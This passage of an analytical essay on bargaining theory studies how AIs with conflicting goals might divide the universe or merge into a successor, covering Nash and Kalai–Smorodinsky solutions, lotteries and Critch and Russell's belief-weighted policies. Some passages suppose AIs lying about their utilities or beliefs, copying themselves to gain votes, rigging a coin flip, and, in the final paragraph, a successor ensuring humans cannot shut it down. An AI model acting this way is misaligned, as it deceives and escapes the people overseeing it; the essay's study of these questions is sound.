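We can recover Alexander's number by dropping the assumption of equal bargaining skill. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* describes an asymmetric version of the solution, in which the parties raise each gain to a power before multiplying. With powers of 0.6 and 0.4, the AIs split the 0.2 saved by avoiding war into 0.12 and 0.08, and end up with exactly (0.6, 0.4). But this counts the paperclip AI's military strength twice, first in what it expects from war and again in its share of the saving. In Rubinstein's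 model, the more patient party has the advantage in haggling, and there is no obvious reason why the AI with the bigger army would be more patient.

### When some matter suits paperclips and some suits thumbtacks

Alexander's point about specialized resources greatly affects the bargain. Suppose that 50 of the 100 units are type A, which can each become three paperclips or one thumbtack. The other 50 are type B, which can each become one paperclip or three thumbtacks. With all 100 units, either AI could make 200 of its favorite object. War again destroys 20 percent, so the winner would make 160. The paperclip AI therefore expects 96 paperclips from fighting, and the thumbtack AI expects 64 thumbtacks.

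| Arrangement | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| War, on average | 96 | 64 |
| Each AI takes half of each type | 100 | 100 |
| The AIs split each type 60–40 | 120 | 80 |
| Best output with a 60–40 ratio of goods | 164 | 109 |
| All of type A to paperclips, all of type B to thumbtacks | 150 | 150 |

Splitting everything 60–40, with no trade afterwards, beats war for both sides but wastes a lot. The paperclip AI would use type B matter, where the matter in each paperclip could have made three thumbtacks, and the thumbtack AI would make the opposite mistake with type A. Producing paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 ratio is much better and lies on the Pareto frontier, but the ratio is rather arbitrary, since a 60–40 mix by number would be a different mix by weight.

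Nash's solution is the last row, (150, 150). The AIs gain 54 and 86 there, and the product of those gains falls if they move in either direction. To make one more paperclip, they would have to use type B matter and lose three thumbtacks.

The implied weights are 1/54 and 1/86, or about 0.61 and 0.39 when rescaled to add up to 1, which is close to 60 to 40. Other weights would give the same outcome. A successor turns type A matter into paperclips as long as the paperclip weight is more than a third of the thumbtack weight, and it turns type B matter into thumbtacks as long as the paperclip weight is less than three times the thumbtack weight, so any ratio between 1/3 and 3 works. The range is this wide because the outcome sits at a sharp corner of the frontier, (150, 150), which is optimal under many sets of weights. A point partway along a straight stretch would be optimal under only one.

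The stronger AI gets no more from the bargain than the weaker one. With the same war damage, Nash's solution stays at (150, 150) as long as the paperclip AI's chance of winning is between about 28 and 72 percent. If that AI built up its forces and raised its odds from 60 to 70 percent, its implied weight would rise, but it would gain no extra paperclips.

Beyond that range, power matters. With a 95 percent chance of victory, the paperclip AI expects 152 paperclips from war, so it would refuse (150, 150). The Nash solution moves to about 175 paperclips and 76 thumbtacks. The thumbtack AI still does well for an AI with a 5 percent chance of winning. It keeps about half of the type B matter because that matter is worth little to its rival.

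So a weak party's prospects depend a lot on whether its rivals want the same resources. When all matter was alike, every gain for the thumbtack AI was an equal loss for the paperclip AI, and each percentage point of military advantage changed the result. Here the two AIs mostly don't compete for the same matter.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky alternative

Some economists think that a party with better possibilities should do better, even when Nash's solution ignores those possibilities. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced the independence of irrelevant alternatives with a requirement that if the options change so that one party could get more at every level the other might demand, that party must not end up with less. They showed that only one solution satisfies the resulting set of axioms.

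Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain while leaving the other no worse off than without a deal. In the example with two types of matter, the paperclip AI could reach about 179 paperclips while leaving its rival with 64 thumbtacks, a gain of 83. The thumbtack AI could reach 168 thumbtacks while leaving its rival with 96 paperclips, a gain of 104. Both AIs can get about 70 percent of their maximum gains, which puts the solution at about 154 paperclips and 137 thumbtacks.

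Nash's solution gives the paperclip AI only 65 percent of its maximum gain and the thumbtack AI 83 percent. Correcting this imbalance requires the thumbtack AI to give up about 13 thumbtacks so that the paperclip AI can have only 4 more paperclips. *Gains from trade* criticizes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for putting fairness first and generally lowering the expected results.

The point (154, 137) is also awkward for anyone who wants to build a successor, because it lies on the straight stretch of the frontier between (150, 150) and (200, 0). The only weights that work there are exactly 3 for paperclips and 1 for thumbtacks, and a successor with those weights would value 200 paperclips and no thumbtacks just as highly. As in the world with uniform matter, the AIs would have to specify the division separately.

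The two solutions agree when the frontier is flat, and *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that money flattens it. If both parties have enough money to pay for any change they want, then under both rules they create the largest possible surplus and split it equally. The post also suggests that agents could use weights in their joint utility function as side payments. That seems risky for AIs with linear values. In a world of uniform matter, a tiny transfer of weight would hand over the whole universe, while near a corner like (150, 150) it would change nothing.

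There are many other rules. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) describes a class that calculates a separate set of weights for each possible outcome, with Nash's solution as an extreme case. In *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, Tatur (2024) asks which outcomes a society could most easily sustain as a norm when its members can break the norm at a cost. The answer can be Nash's solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money, depending on the assumptions about technology. This suggests that AIs' military and industrial technology might affect which rule they follow, as well as what each gets under it.

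*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* favors Nash's solution, partly because it is simple enough for minds in many places to discover independently. It also considers Nash's solution fairer than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in a case where two of three players have the same goal. If cooperation creates a surplus of 1, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half to the shared goal and half to the third player, while Nash's solution gives two-thirds to the shared goal, as if each player had received a third.

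For AIs that can copy themselves, this looks more like a reason to be wary of the Nash solution. Suppose the paperclip AI sent nine copies of itself to the negotiations in the world of uniform matter, and each copy had a veto. Maximizing the product of all ten gains would give the paperclip side nine-tenths of the saving, raising its total from 0.58 to 0.66 with no increase in military strength. The thumbtack AI would presumably refuse to count the copies separately, or bring some of its own. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give the copies no advantage.

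### Weights that ignore power

Alexander's essay also gives an argument for making the bargain depend less on power. A strong AI might be generous to weaker ones because, before it knew how strong it would be, it would have wanted a rule that protected it in case it turned out weak. Issawiki replies that it isn't clear which starting position the AIs should imagine, since some may never have had a chance of being strong. It adds that if every entity counts equally, those that multiply fastest will get the most weight.

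Linear values weaken the argument further. If each AI begins with an even chance of ending up with 60 or 40 units of matter, it expects 50 on average. A promise to share equally would also give it 50, so an AI with linear values has no reason to want the insurance.

Caspar Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), reaches impartial weights in another way. He considers agents in parts of the universe so distant that they can neither communicate nor fight. They can still cooperate if they reason in similar ways, because each agent's decision to help the others is evidence that the others are deciding to help too. He argues that they should all maximize the same compromise utility function, a weighted sum that doesn't favor any agent's values.

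His main argument is that favoritism wastes opportunities. Suppose each of two agents can produce either 100 for itself or 101 for the other. If each gives its own utility 5 percent more weight, it values the first option at 105 and the second at 101, so it chooses the first. Both end up with 100 when they could have had 101. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* proves that when the frontiers are smooth, any difference between the agents' weights means they miss some possible gains. Where the frontiers have corners, small differences seem to do no harm.

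Parties that agree to use one set of weights must still decide what the weights should be. The most familiar impartial method is range normalization, which rescales every party's utilities to run from 0 to 1. Oesterheld objects that some parties would have no reason to accept the result. If a beggar and a millionaire give their preferences equal weight, the millionaire spends half her fortune on the beggar's wishes and gets very little back. The paperclip AI with a 95 percent chance of victory is in the same position. Both AIs' outputs range from 0 to 200, so range normalization weights them equally and produces (150, 150). The stronger AI therefore gets 150, less than the 152 it expects from war.

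The method can also be unfair to parties of equal power. One agent might care almost entirely about an outcome that is rarely possible, while another simply divides outcomes into good and bad. In most decisions, the first agent's normalized utility stays near 0 while the second's can go from 0 to 1, so the compromise will nearly always favor the second agent.

Variance normalization deals with this better. Variance measures how widely an agent's utilities are spread around their average. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), argues that equalizing everyone's variance is the most plausible way to give them an equal say. Suppose there are 100 options. The first agent assigns a utility of 1 to one option and 0 to the rest, and the second assigns 1 to half of them and 0 to the other half. Equalizing their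 variances makes the first agent's favorite option count about five times as much as any option the second agent rated 1.

The result also depends on which options are used to normalize the utilities. If a successor normalized them separately for each decision, it could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The paper therefore recommends normalizing over all the decisions an agent might face.

Still, an equal say doesn't guarantee that everyone benefits. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives an example with two players who would each get 0 without a compromise. One alternative gives the first player −1 and the second player 3. The players' utilities already have equal variance, so the compromise is to maximize their sum, which means choosing that outcome. The first player would do better to stay out.

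Oesterheld proposes a more direct test, that the compromise should give everyone the same expected gain. He also thinks the gains should probably be proportional to the resources each party invests. This makes power matter again, because gains are measured against what each party would get without a deal. The test also needs a common scale for comparing gains, but he points out that a mistake in the scale is less harmful, because everyone still gains something.

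Sometimes no weights can pass this test. In one of Oesterheld's examples, three players have two strawberry cakes and four vanilla cakes between them. The first likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, the second likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and the third likes them equally. They could all gain by swapping cakes. But maximizing a weighted sum gives all the strawberry cake to whoever has the highest weighted utility for strawberry, and all the vanilla to whoever has the highest for vanilla. Unless two players tie, at least one gets no cake. Similarly, if there are more AIs with linear values than kinds of matter, a successor that follows fixed weights will leave some of them with nothing.

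## Paperclips and staples: goals that cannot both be met

Dai's first counterexample to the weighted sum appears in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). One AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, at least if they mean roughly the same thing by "accessible universe". But they can both fail, for instance by fighting a ruinous war or converting half the universe each, so they have something to gain from a deal.

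Dividing the universe doesn't help. An equal split is worth nothing to either AI, and a 60–40 mix of the kind Alexander proposed gives one AI everything it wants and the other nothing. If the paperclip AI gets the 60 percent, it has no use for the rest, but it can't compensate the staple AI with it, because a universe that is 40 percent staples is worth no more to the staple AI than one with no staples.

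Suppose the two AIs build a successor that maximizes the equally weighted sum of their utilities. It will pursue whichever goal it is more likely to reach. If it has a 0.95 chance of reaching the paperclip target and a 0.90 chance of reaching the staple target, it will make paperclips, which gives the paperclip AI an expected utility of 0.95 and the staple AI an expected utility of 0. A staple AI that knows these chances in advance will refuse to merge, even if they differ by only a millionth.

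Flipping a fair coin to choose the goal would give the two AIs chances of 0.475 and 0.45 of reaching their targets. If a war would give each AI a 0.4 chance of winning and reaching its target, and otherwise both would fail, both would prefer the coin. Dai thought the AI with the less likely goal should insist on a chance close to 50 percent. That is right for evenly matched AIs whose war would destroy little, but an AI with only a 20 percent chance of winning a war should accept much less.

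But the successor won't flip the coin. It values a lottery at the prizes' average value, here 0.925, which can't exceed the value of the better prize. So no agent that maximizes expected utility can strictly prefer a lottery to both of its prizes. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a third rational AI, yet agree to merge into one that is irrational under standard decision theory. He suspected that the theory suits individuals better than agents that represent groups.

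Adjusting the weights doesn't solve the problem. With weights of about 0.486 on paperclips and 0.514 on staples (a ratio of 0.90 to 0.95), both goals score about 0.462, and so does every lottery between them, as on the flat frontier in the world of uniform matter. The successor may flip the coin, but it has no reason to. If it later raises its estimate for paperclips from 0.95 to 0.951, it will drop staples altogether, and an outsider who preferred staples could get it to drop paperclips instead with a very small bribe.

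### Drawing lots first

As a fix, commenters on LessWrong have suggested that the AIs bargain over a lottery instead of a single set of weights, then build a successor with the weights that are drawn. Every possible successor is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, and with even odds, the AIs still expect 0.475 and 0.45 before the draw.

Bargaining power now affects the odds of the draw. If each AI has a 0.4 chance of winning a war, the Nash solution gives paperclips about a 49 percent chance of being the chosen goal. This is slightly less than half because paperclips are easier to make. If the paperclip AI instead has a 0.6 chance of winning and the staple AI has a 0.2 chance, paperclips have about a 70 percent chance of being chosen.

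The AIs should flip the coin before they build the successor. If they first built a successor with the goal "paperclips if the coin lands heads, staples if it lands tails", which is a valid utility function, it would expect to score 0.95 after heads and 0.90 after tails. It would therefore prefer heads, and would rig the flip if it could.

If the AIs flip the coin first, the loser has every reason to back out. Dai's example of two countries that roll a die instead of fighting has the same problem. One commenter therefore proposes that both AIs give up their power before the flip. Something must hold their factories and weapons in the meantime, and it can't be an agent that maximizes the weighted sum, since that agent would not flip the coin. A simple machine that hands everything to the successor the coin selects might work, if it could resist interference from two powerful AIs.

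The coin flip is easier to arrange. Each AI could choose 0 or 1 in secret and seal its choice, and they could then open both choices together, with a match counting as heads. Either AI can guarantee a fair flip by choosing its own number at random.

This is an odd compromise, because the AIs agree on an almost even blend of their goals before the draw, but afterwards a single agent runs the universe and pursues only one of those goals. Deleting one of the two AIs at random would have much the same effect. Someone who met that agent later could not tell from its behavior whether a fair bargain or a conquest had produced it. Likewise, a human group with a third of the bargaining power might end up with a one-in-three chance of getting its way, and nothing if it loses.

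This applies only to goals that exclude each other. If the staple AI needed just 30 percent of the universe, a successor with equal weights could satisfy both AIs without a coin flip. Lotteries can also be very wasteful when a good division exists. In the earlier example with two types of matter, a fair coin flip for everything would produce 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks on average, while putting each type of matter to its best use would produce 150 of each.

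### When the chances become known later

The staple AI refused to merge because it knew beforehand that its goal was less likely to succeed. Suppose instead that a survey of the universe's metals, due after the merger, will show that one goal has a 0.95 chance of success and the other only 0.25. Each goal is equally likely to be the easier one.

A successor with equal weights would wait for the survey and pursue the easier goal. Each AI has an even chance that its own goal is the easier one, so each expects 0.475, and neither has a reason to refuse. If the AIs instead drew lots before the survey and built a successor with only the winner's goal, each would still have an even chance of having its goal pursued. But the successor would be stuck with the harder goal half the time, so each AI would expect only 0.30.

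This works less well if the survey is likely to favor one side. If it has an 80 percent chance of favoring paperclips, equal weights give the paperclip AI a 0.76 chance of success and the staple AI a 0.19 chance. The staple AI would probably hold out for more. Raising the staple weight has no effect until it is 3.8 times the paperclip weight (0.95 divided by 0.25), and beyond that the successor makes staples whatever the survey result. So the AIs would need a random draw after all, between equal weights and a successor that always makes staples. This would raise the staple AI's chances, but the successor would sometimes pursue a goal with only a 0.25 chance of success.

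The winner of a draw doesn't always need a weight of 1, though. With the original chances of 0.95 and 0.90, a successor with weights of 0.6 for paperclips and 0.4 for staples makes paperclips, since 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 is more than 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36. But it would switch to staples if the chance of reaching the paperclip target fell below 0.6. The loser of the draw would therefore keep some chance of reaching its target, and the winner would give up little.

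If the AIs are uncertain enough about what they will find, they may not need a random draw. Changing the weights changes how much easier staples must be to make than paperclips before the successor prefers them. When many results are possible, a small change in the weights only slightly shifts the chance that the successor will prefer each AI's product, so the AIs can reach a compromise through the weights alone. But they have to sign before they see the results, and each has a reason to look early.

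### Diamond's objection and Harsanyi's reply

Diamond used a similar choice in his objection to Harsanyi. If a government can give a good to only one of two identical citizens, Diamond would have it flip a coin so that both get a fair chance.

Courts have taken a similar view. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) recounts the case of a seaman called Holmes, who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. Baldwin, the judge at his trial, said the victims should have been chosen by lot. He thought this was the fairest method, and that only methods of this kind guard against partiality and oppression.

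The staple AI has no interest in fairness and would accept a coin loaded in its favor. It insists on a lottery because it would otherwise get nothing from the merger. So a bargain can lead to Diamond's coin flip without his moral premise, but only between parties that can refuse the deal, unlike Citizen B, who can't veto the government's decision.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that accidents of birth already distribute advantages at random. He asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If extra lotteries made things fairer, society would seem to have a reason to reassign everyone's genes at random, which hardly anyone would support. Epstein and Segal answer that people no longer have equal claims to the best genes after the natural lottery, so a second lottery would not make things fairer. They also note that a utilitarian sum gives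 no reason to object to the reshuffle, since the old and new allocations are equally good by that measure.

Harsanyi's point partly applies to a bargain, because an uncertain fact about the world can replace the coin flip, as the result of the metals survey did. This works only if the AIs sign before they learn the result. A staple AI that already knows its goal is less likely to succeed gains nothing from the fact that the result could have favored it.

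Another reply to Diamond is that whoever prefers a coin flip should never stop flipping. If a flip is better than giving the good to A, it should still be better after the coin has selected A, and the government would never hand over the good. Epstein and Segal respond that A and B no longer have equal claims after the first flip. That seems sensible for a government, but anyone who builds a successor that prefers lotteries must design it to reason this way.

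### A successor that maximizes a product

The AIs could build a successor that maximizes the Nash product instead of a weighted sum. The Nash product multiplies the two AIs' expected gains over what they would get without a deal. For simplicity, suppose both would get 0 without one. Making paperclips for certain then scores 0.95 × 0 = 0, and making staples for certain also scores 0. Deciding by a fair coin flip scores 0.475 × 0.45, or about 0.214, so this successor strictly prefers to flip.

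The calculation has to average each AI's utility over the possible results of the coin flip before multiplying. If it multiplied first, the product would be 0 for both heads and tails, so the average would be 0. *unpacking geometric rationality* explains that multiplying utilities can make a mixed strategy, meaning a random choice between actions, better than any single action. The post discusses the work of researcher Scott Garrabrant, who describes the bargainers as agreeing on a policy rather than an action.

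If paperclips are chosen with probability r, the product is r × (1 − r) × 0.95 × 0.90. This is largest when r is one half, whatever the chances of success, so the small advantage that decided the outcome under equal weights no longer matters.

Epstein and Segal give a more general argument for rules of this kind. Independence rules out any preference for Diamond's coin flip, so they replace it with two other conditions. First, if the group is indifferent between two options, it must also be indifferent between a lottery that gives them odds of one third and two thirds and the same lottery with the odds reversed, and likewise for any other odds. Second, if the group is indifferent between two options but its members disagree about them, it must strictly prefer a fair coin flip between the two to either option. Together with continuity and the Strong Pareto condition, these imply that the group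 maximizes a quadratic function of its members' expected utilities, meaning one with squares and products of two utilities but no higher-order terms.

For two parties with positive utilities, one family of such functions is

W = A·(U1² + U2²) + 2·U1·U2,

where A is at least 0 and less than 1. At A = 0, the group ranks options by the product. As A approaches 1, W approaches (U1 + U2)², which ranks options in the same way as the plain sum. The parties could therefore choose something in between, although they would then need a common unit for their utilities, which the product alone doesn't require.

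Suppose the coin lands heads, for paperclips. If the successor calculates the product again, going ahead with paperclips scores 0 and another flip scores 0.214, so it will keep flipping without ever making a paperclip. A trader who controlled the coin could demand a little matter for each flip. *On The Independence Axiom* describes the standard argument for independence in similar terms, saying that anyone who notices an agent violating the axioms can exploit it.

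Epstein and Segal give a less extreme example. Two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and two units are worth 3. The plan that maximizes the product of their expected utilities is to flip a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each then expects 5 + 2 = 7, for a product of 49. After the flip, the plan would leave the winner with 12 and the loser with 2, for a product of 24. Giving both units of money to the loser would raise the product to 10 × 3 = 30, so a group that recalculates after the flip will abandon its plan.

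The group can avoid this by adding to each person's utility, before multiplying, the utility that person would have had if the coin had landed the other way. The plan now scores (12 + 2) × (2 + 12) = 196, and giving the loser all the money scores (10 + 2) × (3 + 12) = 180, so the group keeps to the plan.

The same method works for the successor. After heads, it remembers that tails would have given the staple AI 0.90 and the paperclip AI nothing. Making paperclips scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, while flipping again scores 0.475 × (0.45 + 0.90), or about 0.64. The successor therefore makes paperclips, and the trader can't sell it another flip.

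This makes the successor consistent over time, but its choices depend on events that never happened. Two successors with the same resources and prospects could act differently because their histories differ. Epstein and Segal do not settle when a society's history should begin or what weights it should start with. A merged successor has an obvious starting point, the moment of the merger. Still, once the coin has landed, it pursues only the winner's goal, like a successor that the AIs build after drawing lots.

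### Ngo's coalitional agency

Richard Ngo drew a more radical conclusion in 2025. In his view, a weighted sum does nothing to protect the parties' separate interests once they have merged. They might want the successor to be fair to both, but they can't add fairness to its goal if that goal must be a weighted average of the goals they started with. This makes a merger very risky for parties that can't foresee every situation the successor will face.

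Ngo also pointed out that a party can usually learn another's utilities only by asking, and the other party may lie. A party may also lie about the resources a goal would require if only it has that information. In the staple example, suppose only the staple AI knows how hard staples are to make. If it can convince the other parties that its chance of success is 0.96 rather than the true 0.90, a successor with equal weights will give it the whole universe.

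His alternative, coalitional agency, treats an agent as a group of smaller agents that cooperate and compete under agreed rules. The rules should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by following them honestly. For example, two people can divide a cake by having one cut and the other choose. Members could also vote, take charge of different kinds of decision, or let chance decide whose turn it is. They would bargain over rules that they can apply to unforeseen problems, rather than over outcomes.

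Ngo accepts that such rules are hard to design and that the group may have no beliefs or goals in the usual sense. He hopes a more elaborate version would produce something like them. Prices in an internal prediction market, where members bet on what will happen, would serve as the group's beliefs, and vote results would serve as its goals. He describes this as tentative.

One critic replied that merging AIs should want to reach the Pareto frontier and can do so by building an expected-utility maximizer, after a coin flip if the frontier is flat. Another argued that AIs with truly linear values wouldn't mind a successor that gives everything to whichever of them needs fewer resources to satisfy, provided each had an even chance of being that one. Ngo mostly agreed about the ideal case but was concerned about less ideal ones, where parties exaggerate the resources they need or abandon the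 deal once they discover they will get nothing.

These seem like good reasons to want more than a weighted sum, but some of Ngo's rules work badly for the paperclip and staple AIs. If the paperclip AI divides the universe and the staple AI chooses a share, an equal split leaves both below the 60 percent they need, and with a 60–40 split the staple AI would take the larger share and meet its goal. Letting chance decide who controls each galaxy is no better, because over many galaxies each AI would end up with about half.

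Ngo's preferred voting rule is the random ballot, which selects each member's favorite with a probability equal to that member's share of the votes. With equal votes and a single ballot for the whole universe, it gives the AIs 0.475 and 0.45, and neither gains by lying about its chances of success. But the losing AI must then stay out of every later decision about how to use the universe. If it kept a vote on each galaxy, the two AIs could easily end up with half the universe each, and both would fail.

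## The cake of unknown colour: merging agents that disagree about facts

Parties to a merger may also disagree about the facts. In Dai's second counterexample from 2008, two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. According to a plaque, they can try to open it the next day for $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of $1 at 2. Each is 90 percent sure it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ because they have different priors, the beliefs they held before seeing any evidence.

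If the AIs stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is better than 2. If they merge overnight into an AI whose beliefs are the average of theirs, the merged AI gives each combination a probability of only about 0.45. An attempt is then worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so it keeps its money and leaves the safe shut. AIs that foresee this will refuse to merge.

The disagreement about the combination is a problem in this example only because each AI cares about its own dollar and its own winnings. If they shared a single goal, each would think the other was about to waste a dollar. Each would expect 2.7 in total from the two attempts and 4 from keeping both dollars, so it would welcome the merger.

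### The cake example

Critch and Russell worked out what parties like these should build instead. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. It can give the whole cake to either of them or half to each. Both get a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. Each knows what the other believes, and neither wants to change their mind.

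If the robot halves the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. It could instead give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. If each could get 22 by buying their own robot, neither would agree to share one that halves the cake, but both would agree to share one that bets on the colour.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet if it looks at the cake first and then maximizes the weighted sum of what Alice and Bob can now expect. It gives Bob everything when Alice's weight is below 1/3, halves the cake between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice everything above 2/3. In each case the color makes no difference, because it doesn't affect how much anyone enjoys the cake. At exactly 1/3, halving the cake ties with giving it all to Bob. The robot could let the color break the tie, but Alice would never get more than half,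 so she would expect at most 20. At exactly 2/3, Bob would expect at most 20 for the same reason.

### How the weights shift

The robot can carry out the bet if it chooses a complete plan before it sees the cake and scores the plan by each party's own beliefs. With equal weights, giving a red cake to Alice adds 0.5 × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5 to the score. Halving it adds 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 = 9 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 = 1 for Bob, a total of 10. So Alice should get a red cake and, by the same arithmetic, Bob should get a green one.

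Critch and Russell's theorem extends this to any number of steps. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, at every step, it maximizes

w1 × P1(observations so far) × E1[U1] + w2 × P2(observations so far) × E2[U2]

for some starting weights w1 and w2. P1 is the probability that Alice's prior gives to everything the robot has observed, given the actions it took. E1[U1] is Alice's expected utility according to her own beliefs, updated on those observations. P2 and E2[U2] are the same quantities for Bob.

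The robot judges Alice's prospects by Alice's beliefs and Bob's by Bob's, rather than forming a compromise view of the facts. It then multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what happened. If the weights start at 50–50, a red cake changes them to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which is 90–10 after rescaling. Alice's weight is now above the 2/3 threshold, so she gets the whole cake. If Alice and Bob had agreed about the color, both weights would have shrunk by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged. Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum is therefore the special case in which the parties share their beliefs.

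The multiplication is the same as in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) interprets the robot as acting as though a hidden coin had settled both how the world works and whose goals are correct, so that either Alice is right about both or Bob is. The robot then treats everything it sees as evidence about the coin. Critch calls the coin a fiction, but he suggests that a person who balanced several outlooks in this way might feel that she was discovering answers to moral questions by observing the world.

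An agent like this would also try to open Dai's safe. It would judge each guess by the beliefs of the AI that made it, so an attempt would be worth 2.7 to that AI, while the dollar would be worth only 2. It would save the contents for whichever AI turned out to be right.

The same method might prevent some wars. Suppose all matter is alike, and two AIs each believe they have a 70 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of it. Each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the matter from fighting, and no division of the universe can give both that much. But if they build a successor that simulates the war and serves the simulated winner, each expects 0.7. This requires a simulation that both trust, and the loser ends up with nothing.

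### An agent on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent of this kind. It moves north, south, east or west across a grid representing a frozen lake. Principal 1 wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move will work as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so each move has a 0.2 chance of taking the agent to the wrong neighboring square. They computed the agent's policy with a standard planning method, using 331 sample points to cover the possible weights, and then tested it both with and without slippery ice.

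In the world without slipping, the agent first headed for goal 2, in the top right corner. Each successful move lowered Principal 2's weight relative to Principal 1's, because Principal 2 had given it a probability of 0.8 and Principal 1 had given it 1. After eight successes in a row, that relative weight had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, of its starting value, and at the ninth frame the agent turned toward goal 1. On slippery ice, the agent's first move failed. Principal 1 had considered that impossible, so Principal 1's weight dropped to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

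The researchers also estimated how the losing principal would see its prospects at each position, by running 100 simulations in which the world behaved as that principal believed it did. Principal 2 expected to do well until frame 9, when its estimate fell sharply. Principal 1 could tell after one move that the agent would never reach its goal.

This illustrates the theorem more than it provides evidence about how real AIs would behave. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, one reviewer asked for tests in more varied environments. Another doubted that people would agree to such a policy, because they often prefer a fair deal to a Pareto-optimal one that favors someone else. That reviewer also thought people might be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work.

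### Better forecasters gain weight

Small differences in belief can matter a great deal if they last. Suppose the successor keeps observing a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Alice believes the chance of heads is 60 percent, Bob believes it is 50 percent, and neither ever learns from the results. They start with equal weights. After 100 flips with 60 heads, Alice's weight is about 7.5 times Bob's. After 1,000 flips with 600 heads, it is more than 500 million times Bob's.

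How much Bob keeps depends on the utility functions. If they are logarithmic and all matter is alike, the merged agent splits resources in proportion to the weights, so Bob keeps about 12 percent after 100 flips and practically nothing after 1,000. In the earlier example with two types of matter, where the AIs had linear values, shifting the weights would change nothing until one weight was three times the other, and beyond that point the better forecaster would get everything.

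Economists have studied a similar process in markets. An investor who wants the fastest long-run growth divides her money among the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities she assigns them. When one outcome occurs, the ratio between two such investors' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, exactly as happens with the robot's weights. Blume and Easley (2006) proved in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only beliefs and discount factors (how much people value the future relative to the present) determine who survives in the long run. Starting wealth makes no difference. By analogy, the bargaining power that set the successor's starting weights might eventually make no difference either.

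Blume and Easley also found that the result can fail in incomplete markets, where people can't trade on every possible event. That exception does little to help the parties, because a Pareto-optimal successor in effect settles a bet on everything it observes.

Bob could start out unsure about the coin and learn, but he might learn too slowly. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, showed that some investors vanish even though their average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero. Such investors lose to a Bayesian rival who starts with a finite list of models that includes the true one. But if the list omits the true model, even if it includes one very close to it, the Bayesian vanishes instead. So a party that is confident and slightly wrong may do worse than one that assumes very little.

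This is worrying for humans who merge with AIs. A highly capable AI would presumably predict the successor's observations better than any human group. If the humans insisted on their own beliefs, they could negotiate a large weight and still lose most of it, however good their values were. They could avoid this by adopting the AI's forecasts before signing, because the weights don't shift between parties who agree, but the AI could slant the shared forecasts to favor its own projects. Alternatively, the humans could insist on fixed weights and give up the gains from betting. In the cake example, that would mean expecting 20 instead of 27.

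### Whether capable AIs would still disagree

Very capable AIs might share what they know until they agree. The economist Robert Aumann proved that two agents with the same prior cannot disagree once their current beliefs are common knowledge between them. If AIs start from similar priors, perhaps because they learned from similar data, their weights might barely change after the merger. But the AIs at the safe have different priors, so they could share every observation and still disagree.

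The parties may also prefer not to share what they know. An AI that has secretly seen the cake would rather bet on its colour than reveal it. Critch and Russell avoid this problem by assuming that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account. Critch lists trade in information as an open problem, since Alice might give up some of her weight to learn what Bob has seen.

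The cake example shows that a party can still gain by lying about its beliefs, although one of the NIPS reviewers thought that the rule would remove this incentive because it rewards a party for supplying a model that predicts well. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice claims to think that red and green are equally likely. A red cake moves the weights to 83–17, so she still gets all of it. A green cake now moves them only to 36–64, which leaves her above the 1/3 threshold, so the robot halves the cake. By her real beliefs, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, up from 27. Bob expects only 18, less than he would get if they simply shared the cake.

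### After the bet

A party that loses a bet will want to renegotiate. In the lake example, Principal 2 would have liked to take back the controls at frame 9. Critch and Russell acknowledge that bets make a contract more attractive only if the parties will still honor it after one of them has lost.

This may be less of a problem for AIs that merge as Dai proposed, because the successor replaces them and has no reason to undo a shift in weights it was built to make. But humans would presumably still exist after the merger. If their weight collapsed, they might try to shut the successor down, and it would have a reason to make sure beforehand that they couldn't.

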